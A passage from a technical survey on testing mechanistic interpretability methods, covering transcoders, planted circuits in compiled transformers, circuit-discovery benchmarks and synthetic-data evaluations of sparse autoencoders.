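The match also shouldn't be perfect in a network with superposition. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, activating it leaves small traces of those features in the Jacobian, which a good transcoder should ignore. Nobody has said how to set the penalty so that it removes memorisation but tolerates these traces. Olah tested the idea only on the toy network and asks readers to treat the note like remarks at a lab meeting.

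### A two-step circuit replaced by one step

Olah thought a transcoder's computation could differ only so much from the network's, because a transcoder replaces one layer at a time and has to match the real activations after each. This limit is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, since a latent in an early layer can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) tests this on a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false.

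The first layer has four neurons:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1; otherwise both are 0. Neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the network's activations, so there is no superposition to complicate the result.

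The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, with 32 latents per layer, on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers' outputs perfectly, but no latent in its second layer was ever active. The reconstruction came entirely from eight latents in its first layer. Four of them correspond to the four inputs for which the answer is true, and write both the intermediate values and the final one. The other four detect that one of the pairs matches and cancel the corresponding values. Together the eight latents form a lookup table from the inputs directly to the answer.

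Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, also reconstructed everything perfectly, and they found the planted steps. The second-layer latents read only e, f, g and h, and fired only when the answer was true. So the shortcut depended on letting early latents write to the later layer, and wasn't forced by the data and the sparsity penalty.

#### Why extra decoders are cheap

A decoder is the direction a latent writes to a given layer, and a cross-layer latent has one for each layer it can reach. An active latent can write to more layers without increasing the number of active latents. Some variants limit only that number during training, so they don't penalize extra decoders.

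Other variants penalise a latent's activation multiplied by the length of all its decoders joined into one vector. If the latent writes to N layers with a decoder of length 1 in each, that vector has length √N. The penalty per unit of activation is then 1.41 for one latent writing to two layers, compared with 2 for two separate latents. In an 18-layer network, it is 4.2 for one latent writing to every layer, compared with 18 for separate latents. This lower penalty is useful when layers repeat a feature, which is the case cross-layer transcoders were designed for. But it applies equally when a later layer computes something new from an earlier layer's result.

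The researchers suggest adding up the decoders' lengths separately, so that the penalty for N decoders is N, and letting each latent write only to the next few layers. They had not tested either change when they proposed it. Someone who tried separate lengths on Qwen 3 language models saw little difference in how active latents were distributed over the layers, so the lower penalty from combining lengths may not be the whole explanation.

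#### Signs of the same problem in language models

The researchers trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens of web text. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while the number was similar across layers in the per-layer transcoders. For Gemma-2-2B, they used existing transcoders and traced contributions to the model's top prediction on several dozen prompts. Nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contributions came from the first two layers, while those of the per-layer transcoders accumulated steadily with depth.

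Both results fit the theory, but a faithful cross-layer transcoder would also have more active latents in early layers, because it is supposed to represent a repeated feature once, in the layer where it first appears. The Gemma comparison is even weaker evidence, because the two sets of transcoders came from different sources.

For example, Gemma-2-2B has memorised the MIT software licence and continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer transcoders contain latents that promote forms of "sell" and others that promote present-tense verbs in general. The verb latents fired on 11 of 20 newly written prompts with lists of such verbs and on none of 20 controls. Moderately reversing them made the model predict "selling" instead, and similar steering worked on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these latents. Its circuit ran mostly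 from individual words to the answer, which suggests pure memorisation.

The steering experiment shows that the verb latents correspond to directions that can affect the output, but not that the model normally computes its answer through them. Because the ground truth is unknown, the researchers accept that the cross-layer account could be right here, and that the intermediate step could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

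#### Whether matching every output is enough

One objection is that a shortcut matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about the network's behaviour on new inputs, so the researchers should have tried inputs other than +1 and −1 to see whether the cross-layer transcoder failed where the network and the per-layer transcoders agreed. They thought the test was worthwhile but didn't accept that a shortcut matters only if it leads to wrong predictions. Two methods of multiplication can give the same answer every time, like the Clock and Pizza algorithms for addition, and a transcoder should show which one a network uses.

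The planted circuit itself illustrates the problem. Four one-step units, one for each true case, are enough to compute i:

- ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)
- ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3)
- ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3)
- ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

Their sum equals i on the 16 training inputs and on every fractional input between −1 and 1, and differs from i only outside that range. For example, at a = b = 0, c = 1.5 and d = −1.5, the planted circuit gives 1 and the one-step circuit gives 0. A fairly broad test on new inputs could therefore miss the difference.

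An intervention can distinguish the two-step circuit from the one-step circuit. If we cut the second layer's connections from e, f, g and h, the network's final neuron stays at 0 on all 16 inputs. The one-step circuit has no such connections to cut, so it would still predict 1 on four of those inputs. It may be enough for someone who only wants to predict outputs on ordinary inputs, but predicting the effect of a change inside the network requires the two steps.

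### Compiling programs into transformers

Five neurons are easy to write by hand, but larger circuits need a compiler. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) translates programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations resemble a transformer's parts. Operations that act on each position separately become MLP layers, and those that select some positions and average over them become attention heads.

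One program computes, at each position, what share of the tokens so far are "x". For the text "xacx", an MLP layer first marks each x with 1 and every other token with 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions, and in this model 12 of the 14 dimensions hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the result.

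The separate dimensions make the answer unambiguous, but they also make the network unrealistic, with most weights zero and nothing in superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to compress the models by training one matrix that maps the activations into fewer dimensions, keeping all other weights fixed. The loss penalized differences from the original model in the final output and in the output of every layer. The x-counting model could be compressed to six dimensions without performing worse.

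A sorting model also reached almost perfect accuracy after compression, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original model's. The compiled model gave each possible target position its own dimension, but the compressed model seemed to store the position as a single number. Even this limited training made the compiler's labels inexact.

#### Training a network to contain a known circuit

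Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, accept some training but add losses that hold the circuit in place. They choose which attention heads and MLP layers of an ordinary transformer should carry out each step of a compiled program. The loss then has three terms:

- Behaviour: the network must give the right output when left alone.
- Interchange: interchange interventions on the chosen parts must have the effects that the compiled program predicts.
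- Strictness: the same interventions on parts outside the circuit must leave the output correct.

An earlier method used only the first two terms, and networks trained that way could pass every interchange test while parts outside the circuit still influenced the answer. The strictness term largely prevents this. The resulting weights also resemble those of normally trained networks much more than Tracr's do.

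InterpBench contains 86 such networks, 85 of them based on compiled programs. The other uses a simplified circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task in Sutter and colleagues' Pythia experiments where the model has to name the person who received the mango.

The ground truth is less certain than in a network with hand-set weights. Parts outside the circuit can still contribute a constant, which swapping their activations between inputs can't detect because it is the same for every input. Replacing their activations with averages didn't change the output either, but setting them to zero (zero ablation) did. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the planted circuits are not entirely true, though researchers already considered zero ablation unreliable.

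### Scoring methods on planted circuits

These benchmarks mostly test circuit discovery, which selects existing heads, MLP layers and connections instead of learning new parts. They matter for decomposition because circuit discovery and decomposition methods rely on similar criteria, especially whether the output is preserved after ablation.

A discovery method gives each connection an importance score. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the planted circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen one from outside it. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

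In 2024, Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC, which removes connections and checks the effect on the output, clearly outperformed methods that learn a mask over nodes or connections. ACDC did about as well as edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates the effect of replacing each connection from gradients at several points. Plain edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses a single gradient, did poorly. But the researchers noticed that their networks had unusually small gradients, perhaps because they had trained each network until it passed every swap test. EAP's low score may therefore reflect how they planted the circuits.

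Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compare discovery methods on one planted IOI circuit and on several pretrained language models. Without ground truth for the language models, they score a circuit C of the network N by how much of its preference for the right answer remains after ablating everything outside C:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

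Here m is the difference between the scores of two possible answers, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. Circuit researchers call f faithfulness. Because f compares only outputs, it is weaker than mechanistic faithfulness, which requires the explanation to compute its result the way the network does.

To avoid depending on one circuit size, Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. The area between the curve of f against circuit size and 1 is the circuit-model distance (CMD), where 0 is best. A second measure, the area under the curve, is higher for circuits that perform the task well, even if they outperform the network.

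The table compares results on the planted circuit with those for the same task in GPT-2.

| Method | Planted circuit: AUROC | GPT-2: CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP, activations from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
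| Information flow routes (no ablation) | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 |

Exact patching measures the effect of each connection directly. In GPT-2 it ties with or beats every other method, but on the planted circuit it does worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and they note that the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing several together. Information flow routes show the reverse pattern, with a respectable AUROC and a poor CMD.

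The two columns describe different networks, so they don't prove that a good CMD goes with a wrong circuit. The first column also comes from a single planted circuit. Random scores should average 0.5 but averaged 0.44 here, which suggests that small differences between methods mean little.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) covers the benchmark's next round. It reports that averaging several methods' scores improved the circuits, as did discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. All these gains were measured on output. The published results include no score on the planted circuit for any of the new methods, so they don't show whether those methods recover it more accurately.

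### When the score prefers a worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, test the scoring rule itself. They make altered versions of ten planted circuits from InterpBench by swapping some components for others without changing the circuit's size. Because no discovery method is involved, any error comes from the evaluation.

Each circuit is scored by how closely its output probabilities match the network's on one set of prompts. It is also tested on a second set, by how often its top answer agrees with the network's. A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the one with the better score agrees with the network less often on the second set.

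When activations outside the circuit were replaced with activations from another prompt, the score misranked 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs of altered circuits, depending on the task. In half of these errors, the circuit ranked higher agreed with the network at most about half a percentage point less often than the other, but in roughly a quarter the gap was at least five points. Replacing the activations with zeros produced much worse rankings. On one task, the score ranked a worse altered circuit above the planted one in 72% of comparisons, and those altered circuits agreed with the network 61 points less often on average.

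Geng and colleagues attribute this to context distortion. The parts inside a circuit still receive signals from outside it, and ablation replaces those signals. A circuit may score well because it works with the replacements, regardless of its role in the intact network. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs from circuits found by discovery methods and restored some of the original signals. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking on new prompts as well. The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so the result supports context distortion as one cause but doesn't show how much of the misranking it explains.

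The second test doesn't test mechanism either, since it compares answers, and it also ablates everything outside the circuit. Circuits found by EAP-IG had higher average agreement than the planted circuit on nine of the ten tasks and tied on the tenth. On one task they reached 100%, compared with 97.8% for the planted circuit. Some of these differences may be harmless. The planted circuits specify heads and MLP layers, and Geng and colleagues kept all their outgoing connections, including any that do nothing useful. A method can replace those with connections that help a little. Still, choosing the circuit with the highest agreement would usually not have selected the planted one.

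### Finding variables and explaining parts

Discovery methods locate a circuit but don't show what its parts do. Mueller and colleagues' second set of tests measures whether a method can find a given variable, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. They score the method by running interchange interventions on the features it proposes. The tests use pretrained models, where the ground truth is only a hypothesis, so a low score could mean that the method failed or that the variable doesn't exist. Results on Gemma-2-2B were at chance for the carried digit in two-digit addition.

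A method that learned directions using the hypothesised algorithm as a guide did best. SAE latents generally did no better than individual entries of the activations, even though the researchers used the same procedure to select from both. For the answer's position in Gemma-2-2B, scores averaged over layers were 77% for the guided directions, 63% for single entries and 51% for SAE latents.

Non-linear maps raised some of these scores in the 2025 shared task. For a city's continent in Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose from 75% to 83% or 84%. Arad and colleagues warn that such maps may find variables that aren't in the model, as Sutter and colleagues' results suggest. A planted circuit could test this directly, but the shared task didn't include one for this kind of method.

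In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) label the roles of 163 components in 84 InterpBench networks with planted circuits, and ask language-model agents to work out those roles by experiment. They leave out IOI because the agents might remember published explanations of it.

The best agent chose the right label, out of five, for 79% of components. Always choosing the most common label would be correct for 44%. Another agent correctly described the whole task 83% of the time, but its descriptions of individual components scored only 0.59 out of 1, so it could often tell what a circuit computes without getting the parts right. The stronger agents usually proposed hypotheses that fit their observations. They failed more often when testing those hypotheses, because their plans were incomplete, their code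 had errors or they left questions unresolved.

### Planted circuits and learned ones

InterpBench networks are much simpler than language models. Each performs one small task, and the 84 circuits that Khan and colleagues use have about two components on average. Gupta and colleagues didn't test SAEs on their networks because the networks had too few features for meaningful conclusions. Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled models "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

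When a method fails to find a planted circuit, an experimenter has to check whether the failure comes from the method or from a peculiarity of the planted network. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the right circuit in such a simple network won't give faithful results in a large one. Small gradients may have hurt EAP's performance, though, which is a reason to doubt that argument.

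The absolute-value and XOR experiments avoid part of this problem because their conclusion is about the loss. They show that a transcoder's training can favour a wrong mechanism even when the right one is available and fits perfectly, but they don't show how often this happens in practice. With 16 possible inputs, a lookup table needs only a few latents, but a complete table for a language model would be far too large, so a transcoder might have to learn the intermediate steps.

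Realistic networks can also be harder to evaluate. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits found by discovery methods, using activations from other prompts. They saw misranking in 18.0% of pairs in pretrained models and 8.7% in the planted networks. The tasks also differed, but a scoring rule's error rate on planted circuits may understate its error rate on realistic networks.

Gupta and colleagues propose planting many circuits in one network and assigning variables to directions within a layer instead of to whole heads. That would be closer to the problem that decomposition methods face, where the parts overlap and there is no list of candidates to start from.

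## Synthetic activations with planted features

To test an SAE on overlapping parts, an experimenter doesn't need a network at all. An SAE only ever receives activations, so one can make them up, as Korznikov and colleagues did. Each artificial activation is a sum over known feature directions f_i:

x = Σ_i b_i c_i f_i

Here b_i is 1 if feature i is on and 0 otherwise, and c_i is a random positive amount. The SAE trains only on the sums, and the experimenter can then compare how well it recovers the features with how much variance it explains. No network computes these activations, so the test can only measure whether an SAE finds the features, and it can't be used on transcoders or parameter decomposition.

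The MMCS from the superposition networks averages each feature's highest cosine similarity with any latent, so several features can share one latent. A stricter score, which this section calls the matched cosine, pairs features and latents one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, then averages over the pairs. A latent can also point in the right direction but activate at the wrong times. Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment by Bal in which 22 features each had a dictionary entry with a cosine similarity above 0.90. In a deliberately degraded dictionary, up to 17 of the corresponding latents never activated when their feature was present. The F1 score measures this timing by combining precision, the share of a latent's activations that occur when the feature is present, with recall, the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent activates.

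### Equal and unequal frequencies

Korznikov and colleagues gave their SAEs every advantage in the experiment with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The dictionary had exactly 3,200 entries and the target L0 was 20, the true average. Nobody could set either number correctly for a language model. They compared four kinds of SAE:

- TopK keeps the 20 largest latents on every input.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a whole batch, so the average is 20 but the number varies between inputs.
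- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets anything below it to zero.
- Matryoshka trains several nested dictionaries at once, so that the first few latents must also reconstruct the input by themselves.

When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 0.67 of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Chance can't explain TopK's recovery, since a random direction in 100 dimensions has less than a one in 10²⁰ chance of passing the 0.8 threshold for a given feature.

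Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on active features, which leaves training less room for alternative solutions. The limit doesn't fit the data especially well, because TopK always uses 20 features while the true number varies by input, mostly between about 11 and 29.

In language models, some features are far more common than others. A second version of the experiment reproduced this imbalance, with the most common features on in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAEs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

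Training favors frequent features because each feature contributes to the squared error roughly in proportion to how often it is on. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the rarest half for less than 1%. An SAE that learned only the rarer half, even perfectly, would have almost the worst possible loss. Rare features also appear in fewer training examples.

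TopK's advantage doesn't seem to carry over to real models. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, TopK SAEs with parts frozen at random values stayed competitive with fully trained ones, as did partly frozen SAEs of the other kinds. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's good recovery is an artefact of the simplified data.

### Adding correlation and hierarchy

The features in that experiment are independent, but real features can depend on each other. For example, "golden retriever" never occurs without "dog". *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a larger generator that includes such relations. Its standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time.

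The generator draws a normally distributed number for each feature and switches the feature on if the number exceeds a threshold. The threshold determines how often the feature is on. The numbers depend partly on 25 shared random factors, so features that depend on the same factors in the same way tend to be on together.

A hierarchy then removes some of the active features. It has 128 trees, each extending three levels below its root with four children per parent, for 10,880 features in total. A child can be active only if its parent is, and only one child per parent can be active at a time. A child's amount also grows with its parent's.

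Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 4,096 latents on this data, because they expect any SAE for a language model to have fewer latents than the model has features. They varied the L0 from 15 to 45 and trained five SAEs at each setting. Matryoshka SAEs had the best matched cosine and the best F1, peaking at about 0.88, but their explained variance was poor. For all kinds of SAE, raising the L0 improved recall but lowered precision.

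Linear classifiers trained with labels on the same activations reached an average F1 of 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent features, so the information about these features was linearly readable. The comparison somewhat favors the classifiers, because the SAEs were trained without labels.

Stronger correlations between features raised the explained variance of most SAEs and slightly lowered their F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the SAEs were mixing correlated features into single latents, which uses fewer latents but makes each one a worse detector.

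Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four kinds of SAE on this benchmark and got a different ranking. TopK again recovered the features best, with an MMCS of 0.64 at an L0 of 20 and 0.83 at an L0 of 100. Matryoshka came last, at 0.31 and 0.38. The two papers use different recovery scores and training settings, and it isn't clear which difference reversed the order. Shi and colleagues warn more generally that recovery figures from different synthetic studies don't estimate a common rate.

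#### Matching Pursuit and overlap noise

Matching Pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance on SynthSAEBench but scored poorly on matched cosine and F1. They have no separate encoder. They pick the dictionary entry that overlaps most with the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat this on the remainder for a fixed number of steps.

To see what the method gained from this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the 16,384 features. The features overlap more in fewer dimensions. As the overlap increased, Matching Pursuit's explained variance rose, but its matched cosine and F1 got worse. Explained variance fell for every other kind of SAE.

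A rough calculation suggests why. If the dictionary contains 4,096 random directions, none of them a true feature, the best one removes about 5% of the squared length of any given remainder in 256 dimensions, but less than 1% in 1,536 dimensions. With more entries per dimension, it is easier to find one that points towards the remainder by chance. An ordinary encoder is less able to exploit these chance matches because it calculates all its latents at once from the original activation.

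Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that more expressive encoding in general makes overfitting easier, but Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, got the opposite result with another flexible procedure. For each activation, they search for the non-negative amounts of each dictionary entry that minimise the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the amounts. The penalty makes the amounts too small, so they recalculate the chosen ones without it before using them to update the dictionary. An extra term discourages entries that are active together from pointing in nearly the same direction.

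The tests used 16 synthetic data sets with 768 dimensions, 3,072 to 12,288 features and about 60 active features per input. The new method recovered nearly all the features in every case. The six kinds of SAE in the comparison did worse as the number of features grew and as feature frequencies became more unequal. Even with equal frequencies, TopK's matched cosine fell from 0.98 at 3,072 features to 0.18 at 12,288. Random directions would score at most about 0.14.

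A check by Choi and colleagues shows that explained variance can also be low when the dictionary is good. A plain ReLU SAE trained on the data with 3,072 features had an almost perfect dictionary, with a matched cosine of 0.98, but explained only 0.66 of the variance, about the same as the SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues that had found almost nothing. When Choi and colleagues kept the dictionary and searched for better amounts of each feature, the explained variance rose to 0.89, so the encoder was the weak part. The search helped little when the dictionary was wrong to begin with.

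These experiments show that a flexible encoding procedure needn't overfit, but because the planted features are independent, they don't show how the method would perform on correlated and hierarchical features.

### Perfect reconstruction from dense codes

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) tries to map when SAEs recover features and when they merge them. The data have 256 features in 64 dimensions, with about eight active at a time. In some versions of the data, a fraction of the features come in nested pairs, where the specific feature never occurs without the general one. For one such pair and an ideal encoder, the best possible dictionary replaces the specific feature with a combination of both, much as in the absorption example with "short".

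The experiment follows a protocol from a research agenda on superposition, which fixed the data, the loss and the outcome definitions in advance. Full recovery requires each of the 256 features to have its own latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 between the feature and the latent. A latent merges two features if it is very close to a combination of them but not too close to either one.

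Plascencia trained 200 SAEs across ten settings. None recovered the whole dictionary, and none contained a merged latent. Reconstruction error was at most about 0.1% of the activations' average squared length. But for a typical feature, the most similar latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7, and the share of active latents was 10 to 28 times as high as in the true code. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase.

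Full recovery is a harsh criterion, since a single missed feature counts as failure, but the partial results were also poor. Only 44 of the 200 runs matched any features, and the best setting matched 3.6% of the features on average.

The low error is weak evidence that the latents match the features, because the codes are so dense. In every setting, an average input activated more than 64 latents in a space with only 64 dimensions. That many directions can generally reconstruct any activation, even if they are unrelated to the features. Unlike the SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, these would fail a test that required both good reconstruction and a low L0. The count does include latents with tiny activations, since Plascencia treats anything above 10⁻⁸ as active.

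The sizes of the two terms in the loss may explain why training settles there. At the strongest penalty, λ = 0.01, the sparsity penalty on the correct code is about 0.12 per input, since eight features averaging 1.5 each add up to 12. Missing one of those features adds about 1.1 to the error term. A simple encoder that uses the true dictionary but makes occasional mistakes can therefore have a higher loss than one that reconstructs everything exactly with a dense code. Plascencia lists the encoder as one possible cause, along with the larger number of features, the finite data and the path that training takes.

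Several changes made little difference:

- Training for twice as long at the best setting raised the median cosine similarity from 0.727 to 0.729.
- Switching to the usual way of training, on small random batches, gave nearly the same result about 64 times faster.
- With this faster method, Plascencia trained another 3,300 SAEs across the full range of settings and again found no full recovery and no merging. A third of these had only 128 latents and couldn't have recovered 256 features.
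- Nesting had little effect, even when every feature belonged to a pair. Nesting also makes the specific features much rarer, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Doubling the dictionary to 512 latents helped more, raising the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6% at the same penalty. All the runs use the same set of 256 directions and the oldest kind of SAE, with a ReLU and a penalty on the sum of the latents' activations. Plascencia didn't test TopK or the other variants that researchers developed partly to avoid that penalty's side effects.

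### Benchmarks tested on an oracle and on broken SAEs

For language models, researchers compare SAEs using indirect measures, since they can't calculate recovery. SAEBench is the standard collection of these. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of them:

- Sparse probing trains a classifier to detect a concept, such as a language or a profession, from only a few latents.
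- Sae-probes does the same with 113 data sets instead of five.
- Automated interpretation has one language model describe what activates a latent and another predict from the description when it will be active.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which all doctors are men. It then ablates the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
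- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) ablates the latents that matter most for one class and measures whether the classifier for that class suffers more than the others.
- RAVEL tests whether changing some latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, and leave other facts alone.

Chanin built two broken SAEs from a published one for Gemma-2-2B. The first keeps the encoder but shuffles the dictionary, so its latents activate at the right times but write the wrong directions. The second has random weights and a threshold that gives it the same L0 as the original. A sound benchmark should give both much lower scores than the original.

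| Benchmark | Original SAE | Shuffled dictionary | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

All six benchmarks gave the random SAE a lower score, though it still did fairly well on the first three. Those three failed to detect the shuffled dictionary because they depend only on when latents are active. Their scores work for someone who wants a detector, but they can't support a claim about feature directions. SCR, TPP and RAVEL detected both broken SAEs. TPP's result is uncertain, since the original SAE's score of 0.046 had a standard deviation of 0.029 across repeated evaluations.

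The other test used a perfect oracle on the SynthSAEBench data, with a dictionary of the 4,096 most frequent true features and an encoder that returns their exact amounts. No SAE of that size could track those features better, but 11 of the 35 SAEs that Chanin had trained on the data got higher SCR scores than the oracle.

Chanin also checked whether SAEs with a higher matched cosine got higher benchmark scores. For sparse probing on features that the SAE should cover, the rank correlation was between 0.48 and 0.87. But when the classifier could use 16 latents, its accuracy on single features exceeded 0.99 for almost every SAE, although their matched cosines ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP's correlation was about zero at its standard setting of ten ablated latents. SCR's was 0.65 with ten ablated latents and −0.64 with 500, so SAEs with a higher matched cosine tended to get worse scores with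 500.

Automated interpretation and RAVEL need real text or a real language model, so Chanin couldn't test them on synthetic activations. RAVEL's main score detected both broken SAEs and varied little when repeated, but the audit didn't check it against known features. It has also been less reliable at detecting SAEs with frozen random directions.

Chanin recommends abandoning SCR and TPP. SCR passed the test with broken SAEs but failed the test with the oracle. Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six benchmarks, but it doesn't distinguish a correct dictionary from a shuffled one.

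### How realistic the settings are

An SAE may fail on synthetic data because the data are harder to decompose than real activations, and compression is the most obvious possible reason. The last column of the table roughly estimates how many dimensions a standard method needs to recover the exact amount of each feature in one activation, given the true feature directions. The method finds the set of non-negative amounts with the smallest sum that reproduces the activation. The estimates come from an asymptotic formula in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

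| Experiment | Dimensions | Features | Features per dimension | Active features | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 3,200 | 32 | 20 | 117 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 768 | 16,384 | 21 | 34 | 250 |
| Choi and colleagues, largest | 768 | 12,288 | 16 | 60 | 370 |
| Plascencia, no nesting | 64 | 256 | 4 | 8 | 31 |

Only the first experiment falls short. Even someone who knew all 3,200 directions often couldn't use this method to tell which 20 made up an activation. The task is harder still for an SAE's encoder, which must compute every latent in a single step. If it reads along a feature's own direction, the other active features add noise that is typically nearly half the feature's normal size. At a threshold of 1, it would detect about ten of the 20 active features, along with dozens of inactive ones.

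Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 features per dimension because SAEs for language models often have 32 latents per dimension. But the overlap between random directions depends much more on the number of dimensions than on this ratio. In their data, a feature and its closest neighbour have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.36. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B would overlap that much only if there were more than 10⁶⁰ of them. In SynthSAEBench the similarity is about 0.15, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model of Gemma's size with a billion features would have similar overlap.

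The experiment in 100 dimensions is therefore much more crowded than a language model is likely to be. Recovering the directions is still possible, since TopK found nearly all of them when they were equally frequent. An SAE can learn directions from many activations even if it can't decode each activation exactly. Compression can't explain Plascencia's results, because the space there has twice the dimensions needed.

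SynthSAEBench is also demanding because its SAEs have a quarter as many latents as there are features. A narrow SAE can lower its squared error by mixing several features in one latent, so the loss favours a wrong dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this as part of the problem to solve, since they think SAEs for language models face it too.

In other respects, synthetic data are easier than real activations. Every feature is a single fixed direction, and activations contain only features, plus a constant offset in some versions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a language model. This is persuasive if the synthetic data are easier in all the ways that matter, but the numbers of features, their correlations and their overlaps are all guesses. The feature directions are also random, whereas related concepts in a language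 model may lie near one another. Nobody knows whether that would help or hurt an SAE.

A good result on this data is even harder to transfer to real activations, because real features may not be single directions. Shi and colleagues describe a language model that represents the number of characters in a line of text as a position along a curve. An SAE can approximate a curve with several latents, and more latents give a closer fit. None of these latents has a single correct direction to match, so it is unclear what a recovery score based on cosine similarity measures. Real activations may also contain a dense part that a sum of a few directions can't reproduce. SynthSAEBench doesn't yet include either case, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect SAEs to be difficult to score on curved features even when the experimenter has planted them.

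## Comparison with random controls and with the network's own neurons

Even when researchers don't know a language model's features, they can check how well a decomposition scores when it has had no chance to learn the mechanisms. Suppose an SAE gets 0.90 on a test of how interpretable its latents are. If an SAE with random weights gets 0.50 on the same test, the difference must come from something the trained SAE learned. If the random SAE gets 0.88, nearly all of the trained SAE's score comes from something else.

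This comparison is a null test. If a decomposition fails it, the score is weaker evidence, but the decomposition may still have found the right mechanisms. Passing shows only that the score depends on whatever the researcher randomized. For example, an SAE with absorption should still easily beat a random one because it has learned a lot from the network.

Researchers can test whether a score depends on what the decomposition learned by replacing the decomposition's parts with random ones. To test whether the score depends on what the network learned, they can use a network with random weights, as Sutter and colleagues did with untrained Pythia models.

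### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues put the randomness in the SAE. They trained ordinary SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, and compared them with three controls:

- Frozen decoder: the latents' directions are random and never change. Training sets only the encoder.
- Frozen encoder: the directions that the encoder reads are random and never change. Training sets the decoder and the thresholds above which latents activate.
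- Soft-frozen decoder: the latents' directions start out random and can turn, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. Training sets the encoder freely.

Besides explained variance, they used three of the tests that Chanin audited: automated interpretation (where random guessing would score 0.5), sparse probing with the single most relevant latent, and RAVEL (which measures causal editing).

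The paper's introduction reports that the controls match fully trained SAEs. It lists scores of 0.79 for the controls and 0.85 for the trained SAEs on explained variance, 0.87 and 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. The controls' probing score is from the frozen decoder and their other three scores are from the soft-frozen decoder, though the detailed results give its interpretability score as 0.88. The table gives the remaining scores for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160.

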